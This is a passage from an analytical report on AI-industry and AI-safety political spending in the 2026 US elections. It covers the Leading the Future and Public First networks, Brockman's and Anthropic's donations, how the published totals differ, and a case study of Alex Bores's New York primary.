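OpenAI says the donations came from its president, Greg Brockman, and not from the company. The filings support this, since they list Greg and Anna Brockman as individuals, mention OpenAI only as his employer, and do not include the company among the donors. Reports that OpenAI funded Leading the Future are therefore wrong if they mean the company's own money.

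But OpenAI had a connection to the project. Before the launch, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, held talks with Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, according to The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*. A member of Congress trying to guess what OpenAI will do if she sponsors a bill may also care little about the legal difference between a donation from the company and one from its president.

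Brockman was also the largest donor in 2025 to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, giving it $25 million according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). This money is separate from his donation to Leading the Future, but it could be relevant to federal AI bills because Trump's opposition was one of the main obstacles they faced. There is no evidence that the donation changed Trump's position, and his administration already favoured light regulation before 2026.

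In October 2026, Brockman called for AI safeguards. He and five other technology executives signed a safety accord with Trump, promising to accept independent audits and to prevent AI systems from gaining unexpected access to other systems, according to 鉅亨網's Taiwanese report *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) contrasted his signature with his funding of a group that fights state AI rules.

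The two positions are at least partly compatible. Brockman might think that AI companies should accept audits and also that one national standard would be better than many state laws. He might also distinguish between an accord, which is a promise by the companies that sign it, and a law, which binds every company and carries penalties. This defence is weaker for the campaign against Bores, whose state bill was about the safety of frontier models. Until Congress passes a federal standard, defeating legislators who write state laws leaves the public with fewer enforceable safeguards, whatever the donor would prefer in the long run.

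By then Brockman had already decided against a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to make it and called the matter "so much of a distraction". He was complaining about the attention the donation attracted, which does not show that he had changed his mind about the group's aims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

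The decision somewhat reduced the threat to members of Congress. Andreessen Horowitz had by then provided two thirds of Leading the Future's money, so the group could lose most of its income if the firm stopped giving. But Leading the Future still had more than enough money to repeat its campaign against Bores.

### Meta and other light-regulation groups

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has its own super PACs, which have focused mainly on state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a website that maps the industry's political money, lists Forge the Future, which spends on state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, which works in Illinois. It also lists two dormant committees, META California and American Tech Excellence, which has $45 million. Adding Meta's money to Leading the Future's would therefore greatly overstate the industry's spending on congressional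 races.

Spending on state races could still affect federal bills indirectly, though this would take years. If Meta helps elect state legislators who repeal AI laws or stop new ones, its allies in Washington would have less reason to accept strict federal rules in exchange for preemption.

At the federal level, Innovation Council Action is a newer group with the same goals as Leading the Future, according to Stan's July report. It therefore agrees with the White House on preemption, but this does not show that the White House directs the group or its money.

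### Why the published totals differ

The table shows the Leading the Future network's money from its donors through the end of the election. It excludes any money Build American AI raised from other sources.

| Stage | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | About $75.9 million | Outside donations to Leading the Future, Think Big and American Mission |
| Transferred | $40 million | $20 million each from Leading the Future to Think Big and American Mission |
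| Spent on candidates | $37.6 million | Independent expenditures by all the network's super PACs |
| Left over | Just over $20 million | Money in the bank after the election |

These amounts should not be added together, because the $40 million is part of the $75.9 million and paid for most of the $37.6 million. If the network raised about $76 million, spent $38 million on candidates and had $20 million left, then roughly $18 million went to everything else, including running costs, polling and Build American AI.

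The amount left over comes from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Citation Needed shows no cash remaining, which is hard to reconcile with that report or with the $34 million the network held in October. Citation Needed also reports more money raised, $80.8 million, because it credits Think Big with $5.5 million. The donors it lists account for about $5 million less than its total. One of Leading the Future's early transfers to Think Big was that size, so the tracker probably counted the transfer as new income.

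The group itself has announced even higher figures. In January 2026 it said that the whole network, including its nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in hand. By coincidence, Koltai later reached the same $125 million total from the FEC records, and Guardrails Alliance, a campaign site that follows the network's spending, shows $125.5 million. But double counting in the filings cannot explain the announced total, because the announcement came before Andreessen Horowitz's second $25 million.

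The super PACs' filings for 2025 show $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in hand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). If the announcement of $125 million was accurate, the nonprofits raised the other $74 million in less than five months and spent all but about $20 million of it before the election year began. It seems more likely that the $125 million included pledges, perhaps the second $25 million that Brockman later decided not to give. By April 2026 the announced total had risen to more than $140 million, almost twice what donors had given to the super PACs.

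Other totals cover more groups:

- Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) counted more than $237 million raised by 17 committees as of June.
- CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported more than $200 million for the two biggest AI groups, using totals that the groups supplied.
- The Campaign Legal Center estimated that AI donors had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits, including those that want stronger safeguards.
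- Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, cited $107 million raised and $55.5 million spent by AI-focused committees in federal races as of August.

The spending totals are more reliable than the fundraising totals, because super PACs must report each large independent expenditure within days and have no reason to include pledges. But the announced fundraising figures may have mattered more as a threat to members of Congress. A member who read in January 2026 that the network had raised $125 million could not easily have known that its super PACs had received less than half of that.

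## Campaign finance filings: Public First and Anthropic's donations

Two former members of Congress launched the Public First network in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, leads Defending Our Values PAC, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* reports that the network hoped to raise $50 million and that Carson said failed attempts in 2025 to override state AI laws had helped him find supporters.

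When Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, it listed four priorities that the group wants politicians to share:

- more public information about how frontier AI companies manage risks
- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

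The list does not include loss of control, although Anthropic warned in the same announcement that AI systems could act outside their users' control. A candidate could therefore agree with all four priorities and have no opinion on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The position on preemption allows a trade like the one Obernolte and Trahan proposed, if the federal safeguards are strong enough.

### The route to the super PACs

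Public First Action had given its three super PACs $24.3 million by late October 2026, according to FEC filings that Koltai examined. One of the three, Public First PAC, passed almost all of its money to the other two.

| Recipient | From Public First Action | From Public First PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Public First PAC | $1.0 million | – |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Democratic) | $15.4 million | $4.0 million |
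| Defending Our Values PAC (Republican) | $7.9 million | $0.3 million |

As with Leading the Future, adding up every committee's income would count some money twice, because Public First PAC's income already includes the $4.3 million in the last column.

Most of Public First PAC's own money came from individuals. Citation Needed's tracker groups donors by employer, so the $3,154,900 it lists under "Anthropic PBC" is the sum of gifts from six people who work there, not a donation from the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million. Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave $999,900, and Jan Leike, who leads the company's alignment research, gave $400,000. Outside Anthropic, the largest individual donor was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000.

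Donors other than Public First Action gave the three super PACs a total of about $4.3 million. About 85% of the super PACs' known income therefore came through the nonprofit, which does not publish its donors. The true share may be a little lower, because the latest dated individual gift in the tracker is from June.

Even the disclosed donations were slow to become public. Amodei donated on 4 May, and *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported it in mid-July, after the June primary in New York in which the network spent the most.

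The network spent $23.3 million in 14 races, according to a snapshot by Citation Needed. More than half, $13.2 million, supported Alex Bores. The network spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. It spent nothing opposing Democrats and $838,300 opposing Republicans, most of it against one candidate in a Florida district where it supported another Republican.

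Two of the smaller sums are more relevant to federal bills than their size suggests. Defending Our Values spent $998,700 supporting Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who in November became one of the SAFE AI Act's three authors. Her case is equally consistent with safety-aligned money encouraging members to sponsor bills and with the network choosing a member who already favoured safeguards, and the filings don't show which happened. The same super PAC spent $808,300 supporting Kevin Hern, the Oklahoma Senate candidate whom American Mission also supported. When both camps back the same person, at least one of them is probably paying for goodwill rather than for a position on AI, and Hern's result is weak evidence of which policy won.

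### Anthropic's two donations

Anthropic announced its first donation, of $20 million, on 12 February 2026. As reasons, it cited the speed of AI progress and a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. It also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political groups on the other side.

On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million. It pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and argued that governments needed time to prepare for such systems. Anthropic also asked for more than it had in February. It now considered transparency insufficient and wanted developers to test models that pose catastrophic risks and submit the findings to independent evaluation. It also wanted governments to be able to fine companies and, ultimately,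 to slow or block the release of dangerous models. These requests are much closer to an evaluation bill than the four priorities were.

Anthropic wrote in July that both donations were only for public education and policy work, and could not be used to elect or defeat federal, state or local candidates. It had not mentioned this condition in February, and journalists assumed that the money was for campaigns, as in the Bloomberg Government headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

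Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* made the restriction on the first gift public in April. A spokesperson told the publication that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". The statement did not mention state or local elections. Anthropic may have widened the condition later, or the spokesperson may have answered only the question asked, which was about federal law.

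That question was whether the donation complied with the ban on political giving by government contractors. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Federal contractors may not give to parties, political committees or candidates for federal office, according to the Washington Examiner. They may give to a 501(c)(4) group, which may then fund a super PAC. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that a contractor would still break the law if it earmarked its gift for the super PAC, but that the FEC tends to overlook such violations. The commission did fine one contractor, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 for giving $300,000 to a super PAC.

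A condition against election use is the opposite of an earmark, so it gives Anthropic a good legal defence. Legal caution could fully explain why the condition covers federal elections, although Anthropic did not give that reason in either announcement. The condition also covers state and local elections, which goes further than the ban the newspaper described.

### What the condition can achieve

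Dollars are interchangeable, so a donor who pays for one activity may free up other people's money for another. The tax rules for 501(c)(4) groups can strengthen this effect. Transformer notes that people usually read these rules as limiting election work to less than half of a group's spending.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a nonprofit has $30 million from donors who attach no conditions. It can spend just under $15 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. This raises the group's budget to $50 million and its limit on election spending to just under $25 million, all of which can come from the other donors. The company has raised the limit by $10 million without paying for any campaign advertisements.

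The condition restricts the group more when it raises less from other donors. If it raised only $5 million from them, it could spend no more than $5 million on elections, however much the company gave.

Public First Action seems to have had plenty of money from other donors. It announced on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That leaves at least $60 million from others, more than twice what the super PACs had received from the nonprofit by late October. Public First Action could therefore have complied strictly with the condition while still funding its super PACs, and the condition probably did not reduce its election spending.

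The $80 million is the group's own figure and deserves the same suspicion as Leading the Future's announcements. It may include pledges, or money that donors gave directly to the super PACs. Even if other donors gave only $30 million, half of the $60 million, that would have covered the transfers.

The dates in Citation Needed are slight evidence on whether Anthropic's gift freed up money. Citation Needed dates only one transfer from Public First Action to before the February announcement, a payment of $50,000 in December. Between 17 and 24 February, starting five days after the announcement, the nonprofit sent its super PACs $5.5 million. The gift may have made the group confident enough to spend other donors' money on elections. The group may also have been preparing for the first primaries in early March, which would have required the money then anyway.

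Some advertisements also fall between education and electioneering. Public First Action ran advertisements saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him and urge him to support AI safeguards. According to Transformer, the tax authorities might not count this as election work because the advertisements did not ask anyone to vote for him. No public filing shows whose money paid for them. If Anthropic's condition allows advertisements like these, its money can buy favourable publicity for sitting members of Congress, which is much of what a member would want from a super PAC.

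### Whether members could rely on the money

In Chamon and Kaplan's terms, a rival group's money weakens a threat only if members of Congress expect the group to spend it defending them. For two months after the February announcement, members had reason to believe that Anthropic's $20 million could be spent this way. Transformer argues that the misunderstanding probably helped Public First, because the group looked like a credible counterweight without having to spend the money. After learning of the restriction, Transformer called the group "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger".

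The "paper tiger" judgement has not held up well. At the time, the network's super PACs had reported spending $3.48 million, and Citation Needed's later total is almost seven times that. The group also announced raising $20 million in the last ten days of June, the period in which Bores lost the most expensive race. Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the other side's spending. If the figure is right, the loss did not deter its donors.

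Carson used the announcement to promise that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". This offers members a defence against the threat that Leading the Future poses. Like that threat, the promise can influence many members with one reserve of money, as long as few of them need help at once. But members who judged the reserve by the headline totals would have overestimated it. If Public First Action had about $100 million after Anthropic's second gift, it could not use $40 million of that for elections, and the tax rules would keep its election spending below about $50 million.

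### Employees, executives and AnthroPAC

Anthropic's condition applies only to the company's money. Employees of federal contractors may donate as individuals, so Amodei's $1 million can pay for campaign advertisements even though the company's $40 million cannot. Calling both "Anthropic money" hides the difference between company and personal donations, as does calling Greg Brockman's donations "OpenAI money". Members of Congress may care little about the difference in either case.

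Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had also registered AnthroPAC, a traditional political action committee that will give to candidates of both parties. Its money comes from voluntary employee contributions, which federal law caps at $5,000 per person per year. Matching Amodei's one donation to a super PAC would take 200 employees giving the maximum. Unlike a super PAC, AnthroPAC can give directly to members' campaigns, so it is better suited to gaining access than to threatening or defending anyone. Many large corporations have a PAC of this kind.

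Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, has donated to Republicans outside the AI networks. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, reported that he gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, reported another $5,300 for Senator Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Shultz, who is openly critical of Brown, links these donations to Anthropic's attempts to win favour with the Trump administration. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but Brown's politics may also have changed. Brockman's $25 million donation to Trump's super PAC, a hundred times Brown's gift to the Senate Leadership Fund, raises the same question of whether the donor was seeking access.

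### The conservative project and other groups

In July, Public First Action launched a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic announced its second donation four days later. The restricted money can be used to persuade conservatives about a policy, but there is no evidence that it paid for this project.

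The project could matter more for federal bills than many of the network's campaign advertisements, because even after the Democrats' victory a safety bill will need Republican votes in the Senate. But this kind of spending, like Build American AI's issue campaigns, does not have to appear in FEC records, so outsiders cannot easily check how much of the $15 million the group has spent or where.

Other networks besides Public First also opposed the light-regulation groups. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts spending by AI safety and "AI populist" super PACs at $44.4 million as of 6 November. Public First's super PACs had a known income of about $29 million, so unless they received much more late in the campaign, other groups spent at least $15 million. Gage classifies two of these groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, as populist. Their spending makes it riskier to ally with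 the AI industry, but it is weaker evidence of support for testing frontier models, since a voter or donor can resent AI companies without caring whether their models are tested.

Gage's figure of $27.9 million for the light-regulation side is probably incomplete, because Leading the Future's network alone spent $37.6 million. The safety and populist groups together spent more than either amount. Public First alone probably spent less than its main rival, though by a much smaller margin than seemed likely in April.

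### Disclosure

*Transformer*'s "AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them" criticised Public First in April for asking AI companies to be transparent while concealing its own donors. By then the nonprofit had sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic was its only publicly known donor, and a condition barred the use of Anthropic's money for elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from donors whom voters could not identify. By late October the nonprofit had sent its super PACs $24.3 million.

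Public First Action declined to discuss its donors as a matter of policy. Its spokesperson said the group was raising the public's call for safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". This response does not answer the criticism. Cohen told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". Both parties do it, but the practice can still leave voters uninformed. Transformer itself acknowledged that secrecy about powerful AI models poses a different danger from secrecy about donors. Supporting disclosure about models but not donors looks bad, but it is not strictly inconsistent.

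Leading the Future is more open than Public First about its donors, whom its super PACs name, but it may be less open about whom it pays. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a May complaint alleging that two of the network's super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, used shell companies to hide the recipients of their spending. Donors' names matter more than recipients' to a voter who wants to know whose interests an advertisement serves. Withholding donors' names as Public First does is legal, while the alleged use of shell companies may not be.

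Both networks have also benefited from gaps in the contractor ban. Transformer reports that Perplexity, a government contractor, gave $100,000 to the super PAC Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. Anthropic gave 400 times as much, but to a nonprofit and with a condition not known to apply to Perplexity's donation.

### Self-interest

The Campaign Legal Center treats the two camps alike, naming both Anthropic and OpenAI in its description of a very small group of companies, executives and investors who profit from AI and want to decide how the government regulates it. It says the money is meant to elect friendly candidates, which fits Anthropic's donations poorly given the condition attached to them. Its broader point about policy still applies to Anthropic, which openly wants to influence the rules for its own industry.

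Critics differ on what Anthropic would gain. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) wrote that a patchwork of state rules favours Anthropic and Public First. It does serve their policy goals, because the state laws stay in force while Congress does nothing, but it less clearly helps Anthropic's business, which has to comply with all of them. A better argument is that strict rules could cost Anthropic's rivals more, since Anthropic already supports testing and publishing results. Its proposals on China would help it more directly, because tighter export controls and measures to stop foreign developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones would hold back some of its competitors.

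Anthropic denied in February that the policies were for its own benefit, saying that good regulation means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also wants transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which addresses the common charge that large companies use regulation to crush small ones. By July it supported penalties and a government power to block releases. A company thinking only of its profits would have little reason to let a regulator block its best product, unless it expected the power to be used mainly against others or never to become law.

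Leading the Future's main donors do less well on the same test. They have large stakes in AI companies and want fewer restrictions on them, so their position matches their financial interests at almost every point. They may still sincerely believe their arguments against state rules, and their financial interest does not make those arguments wrong. A general commitment to safeguards is easy for Anthropic to make. The specific duties it accepts when a bill would impose them on Anthropic itself are better evidence of its motives.

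## Case study: Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

The two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries in 2026, including $21.3 million on messages for or against Alex Bores, by Sledge's count. Bores, a 35-year-old Democrat in the New York State Assembly, was running for an open House seat in Manhattan. He had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, and Leading the Future had promised to spend millions to defeat him.

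The 12th District runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person of any congressional district, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report. Jerry Nadler, its Democratic congressman, announced in September 2025 that he would retire. Democrats win the district so easily that their primary on 23 June 2026 would in practice choose his successor. That primary was wide open, and the research on persuasion suggests that advertising matters most in primaries.

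### The RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Bores sponsored it in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the state Senate. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that version required developers of frontier models to adopt safety and security protocols before releasing a model and to give those protocols to the authorities. Developers also had to review safety annually and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

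The RAISE Act is mainly a transparency law. Developers assess their own models, and the state can penalise them for failing to report or for making false statements. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in Congress would go further by having the government test the models.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws. She signed only after legislators agreed to amend it. In her approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company had to comply with the law during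 the campaign.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the heaviest duties | Computing used in training | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| New oversight office | None | In the Department of Financial Services |

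The amount of computing used to train a model still determines whether the law covers it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies that build such models are "large frontier developers" if they also meet the revenue test. Descriptions of the law from early 2026 can be confusing because the signed text still had the old thresholds. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), for example, described the agreed amendments before the legislature had passed them.

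Lawyers and journalists disagree about how much the amendments weakened the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found the core transparency requirements "largely intact". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described a near-total rewrite based on a weaker California law, SB 53. These accounts are compatible because companies must still publish protocols and report incidents, but the maximum fines fell by 90%. A company with $500 million in revenue would lose only 0.2% of it to a $1 million fine.

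### Lobbying over the amendments

Large technology companies lobbied on the RAISE Act while it awaited Hochul's decision. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like it. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the industry lobbied. According to Route Fifty, her first offer copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, and California had significantly changed that law at AI developers' request. New York's legislators then won back some stronger provisions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the final law goes beyond California's on incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight.

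This sequence suggests, but does not prove, that lobbying influenced the law. Hochul may have wanted the same rules as California for her own reasons, or may have thought a law resembling California's would better survive Trump's order. If the lobbying worked, it cost much less than the campaign against Bores. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent its first $120,000 on attack advertising in December 2025, the same month Hochul got the fines cut by 90%. Neither Alphabet nor Meta appears among Leading the Future's donors.

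Leading the Future's attack on Bores could also have pressured Hochul, since it began while the bill was on her desk, but no evidence connects it to her amendments.

### The first target

Leading the Future announced on 17 November 2025 that Bores would be its first target. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) quotes a statement in which the group's leaders accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's progress in AI. Bores (2026) recalled that the group first pledged to spend "millions" against him, then raised the figure to at least $10 million three weeks later.

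The super PAC's first advertisement focused heavily on criticising Bores for wanting to regulate AI at the state level (CNN, 2025). An early advertisement warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU. The argument was poorly timed, because Hochul was then rewriting the RAISE Act to match California's law. The amended act also lets the state accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk.

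In January 2026, Think Big shifted its focus to Bores's work from 2014 to 2019 for Palantir, a data analysis company whose contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has made it unpopular with Democrats. Think Big reported spending $326,000 on a television and online advertisement claiming that Bores had earned hundreds of thousands of dollars by "building and selling the tech for ICE", according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* quotes another of its lines: "ICE is powered by Bores' tech."

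The public evidence does not support the advertisement's central claim. Bores was at Palantir while it held the ICE contract, but he says he never worked on it and kept immigration work out of a Justice Department contract he did work on. His campaign said a database patent in his name was for reading banks' loan records, not for ICE. He also says he left Palantir over its ICE work, although City & State notes that the controversy had begun well before he resigned. These are mostly his own accounts, and outsiders cannot easily check who worked on what inside Palantir.

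Bores sent Think Big a letter demanding that it stop running the advertisement. Josh Vlasto, who works with Leading the Future and Think Big, refused and challenged Bores to publish full details of his work and pay. Vlasto also had to explain the network's own link to Palantir, whose co-founder Joe Lonsdale was among the network's donors. He said that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican arm, which was not advertising in the race. If so, Lonsdale gave at most $250,000, the total that American Mission raised from outside the network.

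In *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), Bores said he had expected attacks that had little to do with AI policy. An advertiser trying to defeat a candidate will choose the most damaging message, whatever its own reason for opposing him. City & State (2026) reported that another super PAC attacked Brad Lander, a candidate in a neighbouring district, over Palantir because the city had invested in the company while he was comptroller.

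The network's choice to attack Bores over ICE affects what other politicians could learn from the race. Any votes he lost over ICE are not evidence of whether voters wanted AI regulation. A member of Congress whose constituents support AI safeguards could still fear that the network would attack her over something else, but she would have less to fear than Bores did if her record had no comparable weakness.

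### How Bores used the attacks

Bores welcomed the publicity, telling *Wired* in November that he wanted to thank the super PAC for its "partnership" in drawing attention to AI regulation. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, said on the day of the announcement that the attacks strengthened his reputation on AI safety. Bores also raised money nationally. As of February, most contributions to his campaign had come from outside New York City and only 12% from inside the district.

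In an essay published a week before the primary, Bores argued that the race would show other politicians "whether AI can be checked at all". This argument was a good way to raise money and recruit volunteers, but it also made a defeat more useful to Leading the Future, because voters and politicians who accepted the race as a test of AI regulation might conclude from his loss that AI could not be checked.

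### Safety-aligned money

For the first three months, the network attacked Bores and no one spent significant money defending him. On 19 February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him. By then his opponents had spent $1.1 million.

| Date | Leading the Future network, against Bores | Public First network, for Bores |
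|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $0.4 million | – |
| 19 February | $1.1 million | $0.5 million |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | More than $10 million |
| Final | About $8.1 million | $13.2 million |

*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) is the source of the figures for 17 June. It also reports that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged $3.5 million to help Bores. Wimbish reported that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by unions and progressive groups, spent $250,000 on two videos about how much AI billionaires wanted Bores to lose.

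By early June, four super PACs had spent a combined $6.5 million supporting Bores or attacking his opponents. Outside spending on his side eventually reached about $19 million, roughly two thirds of it in the last two and a half weeks of the campaign.

The money also gave his rivals an argument against him. At a debate on 4 June, Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, agreed that it was bad for an AI company to spend millions to defeat Bores, but added that Bores was "not telling you the story about Anthropic", Fortune (2026) reported. Larsen's involvement led to similar accusations about the cryptocurrency industry. Bores had presented himself as a lone candidate fighting the technology industry, which was harder to believe once part of that industry was his largest outside supporter.

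### The rival polls

In early March, both networks gave polls to Transformer, which published them in *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Public First Action's poll showed Bores narrowly leading with 20%. Leading the Future's poll showed him at 11%, far behind Jack Schlossberg, a social media personality and grandson of President Kennedy.

| | Public First Action | Leading the Future |
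|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% |
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% |
| Undecided | 30% | 36% |
| Likely voters interviewed | 608 | 300 |
| Dates | 26–27 February | 22–25 February |

The last three rows come from surveys by Public Policy Polling and Schoen Cooperman Research whose results match the two networks' figures exactly. The interviews took place within a week of each other, so opinion had little time to change. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gaps. If both polls had been simple random samples of the same voters, a nine-point gap on Bores would occur less than once in a thousand pairs of polls, and the 13-point gap on Lasher would be even rarer.

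The pollsters must therefore have differed in whom they interviewed, how they weighted the answers or what they asked. The two state legislators did much better in Public First Action's poll, and Schlossberg did better in the other. Public First Action's sample may have included more regular primary voters, who would know their local legislators, while the other sample may have included more people who recognised the Kennedy name. Each network also had an incentive to publish only favourable polls.

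A poll for George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican who was also running, put Bores at 11%, the same as Leading the Future's figure. A Hart Research poll a week later put him at 19%. The June result doesn't settle which network was right in March, because more than three months of campaigning came in between.

Brad Carson of Public First claimed that Leading the Future had spent nearly $2 million on smearing Bores, "and the result is that he's leading the primary". The poll could not support this, because a one-point lead among 608 people is effectively a tie, and measuring the attack's effect would require a poll from before it began or a similar group of voters who had not seen it. The earliest poll in public lists of the race began on 4 February, 11 weeks after the network's announcement.

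Repeated polls by the same company are more useful, because its methods usually stay similar:

| Pollster | Dates | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman | 4–9 February | 9% | 8% | 23% |
| Schoen Cooperman | 22–25 February | 11% | 6% | 23% |
| GQR | 25 February–2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| GQR | 12–14 May | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| Hart Research | 9–13 March | 19% | 14% | 22% |
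| Hart Research | 6–9 May | 21% | 20% | 17% |

GQR found that Bores had gained 15 points during the spring, while Hart found a gain of only two. Both found that Lasher had risen and Schlossberg had fallen. Lasher gained 12 points in GQR's polls without help from the AI networks, so even a large rise for Bores did not necessarily come from their spending. Bores and Lasher, both experienced state legislators, may have gained as voters began to pay attention and chose between them.

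### The result

Lasher won with 41,940 votes (38.9%) to Bores's 37,637 (34.9%). Schlossberg came third with 10.9%, and Conway received 6.1%. Lasher then won the seat in November.

Lasher led Bores by 4,303 votes out of 107,890. An independent Emerson College poll in mid-May had put Lasher ahead 22% to 20%, with 32% undecided. Over the next five weeks, when the AI groups spent most of their money, Lasher gained about 17 points and Bores about 15, so the gap between them hardly changed.

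### Reconciling the spending figures

Published totals for the race range from about $21 million to $29 million, mainly because they include different groups.

| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network, against Bores | About $8.1 million |
| Public First's network, for Bores | $13.2 million |
| Public First's network and Larsen's super PAC, for Bores | $16.5 million |
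| All safety-aligned groups, for Bores | About $19 million |
| Super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, for Lasher | About $10 million |

The first two rows add up to Sledge's $21.3 million. Rogelberg's $27 million is the $19 million for Bores plus a rounded $8 million against him. WYSU counted more than $29 million from AI and technology groups, including $23 million from groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That $23 million is higher than Sledge's figure, probably because WYSU treated more committees as linked to the two companies. One small super PAC supporting Bores, for instance, had an Anthropic employee as its only known donor.

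Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York for whom Lasher had once worked, spent $10 million on Lasher's behalf. These totals exclude that money because Bloomberg was not part of the dispute over AI. Reports that mention only the AI money can therefore give the false impression that Lasher won without a rich supporter.

On election night, Bores said that his opponents had spent more than $10 million to make an example of him. That figure matches their pledge, but they actually spent about a fifth less. The candidates' own campaigns had raised much less by early June, with $3.7 million for Bores and $2.6 million for Lasher.

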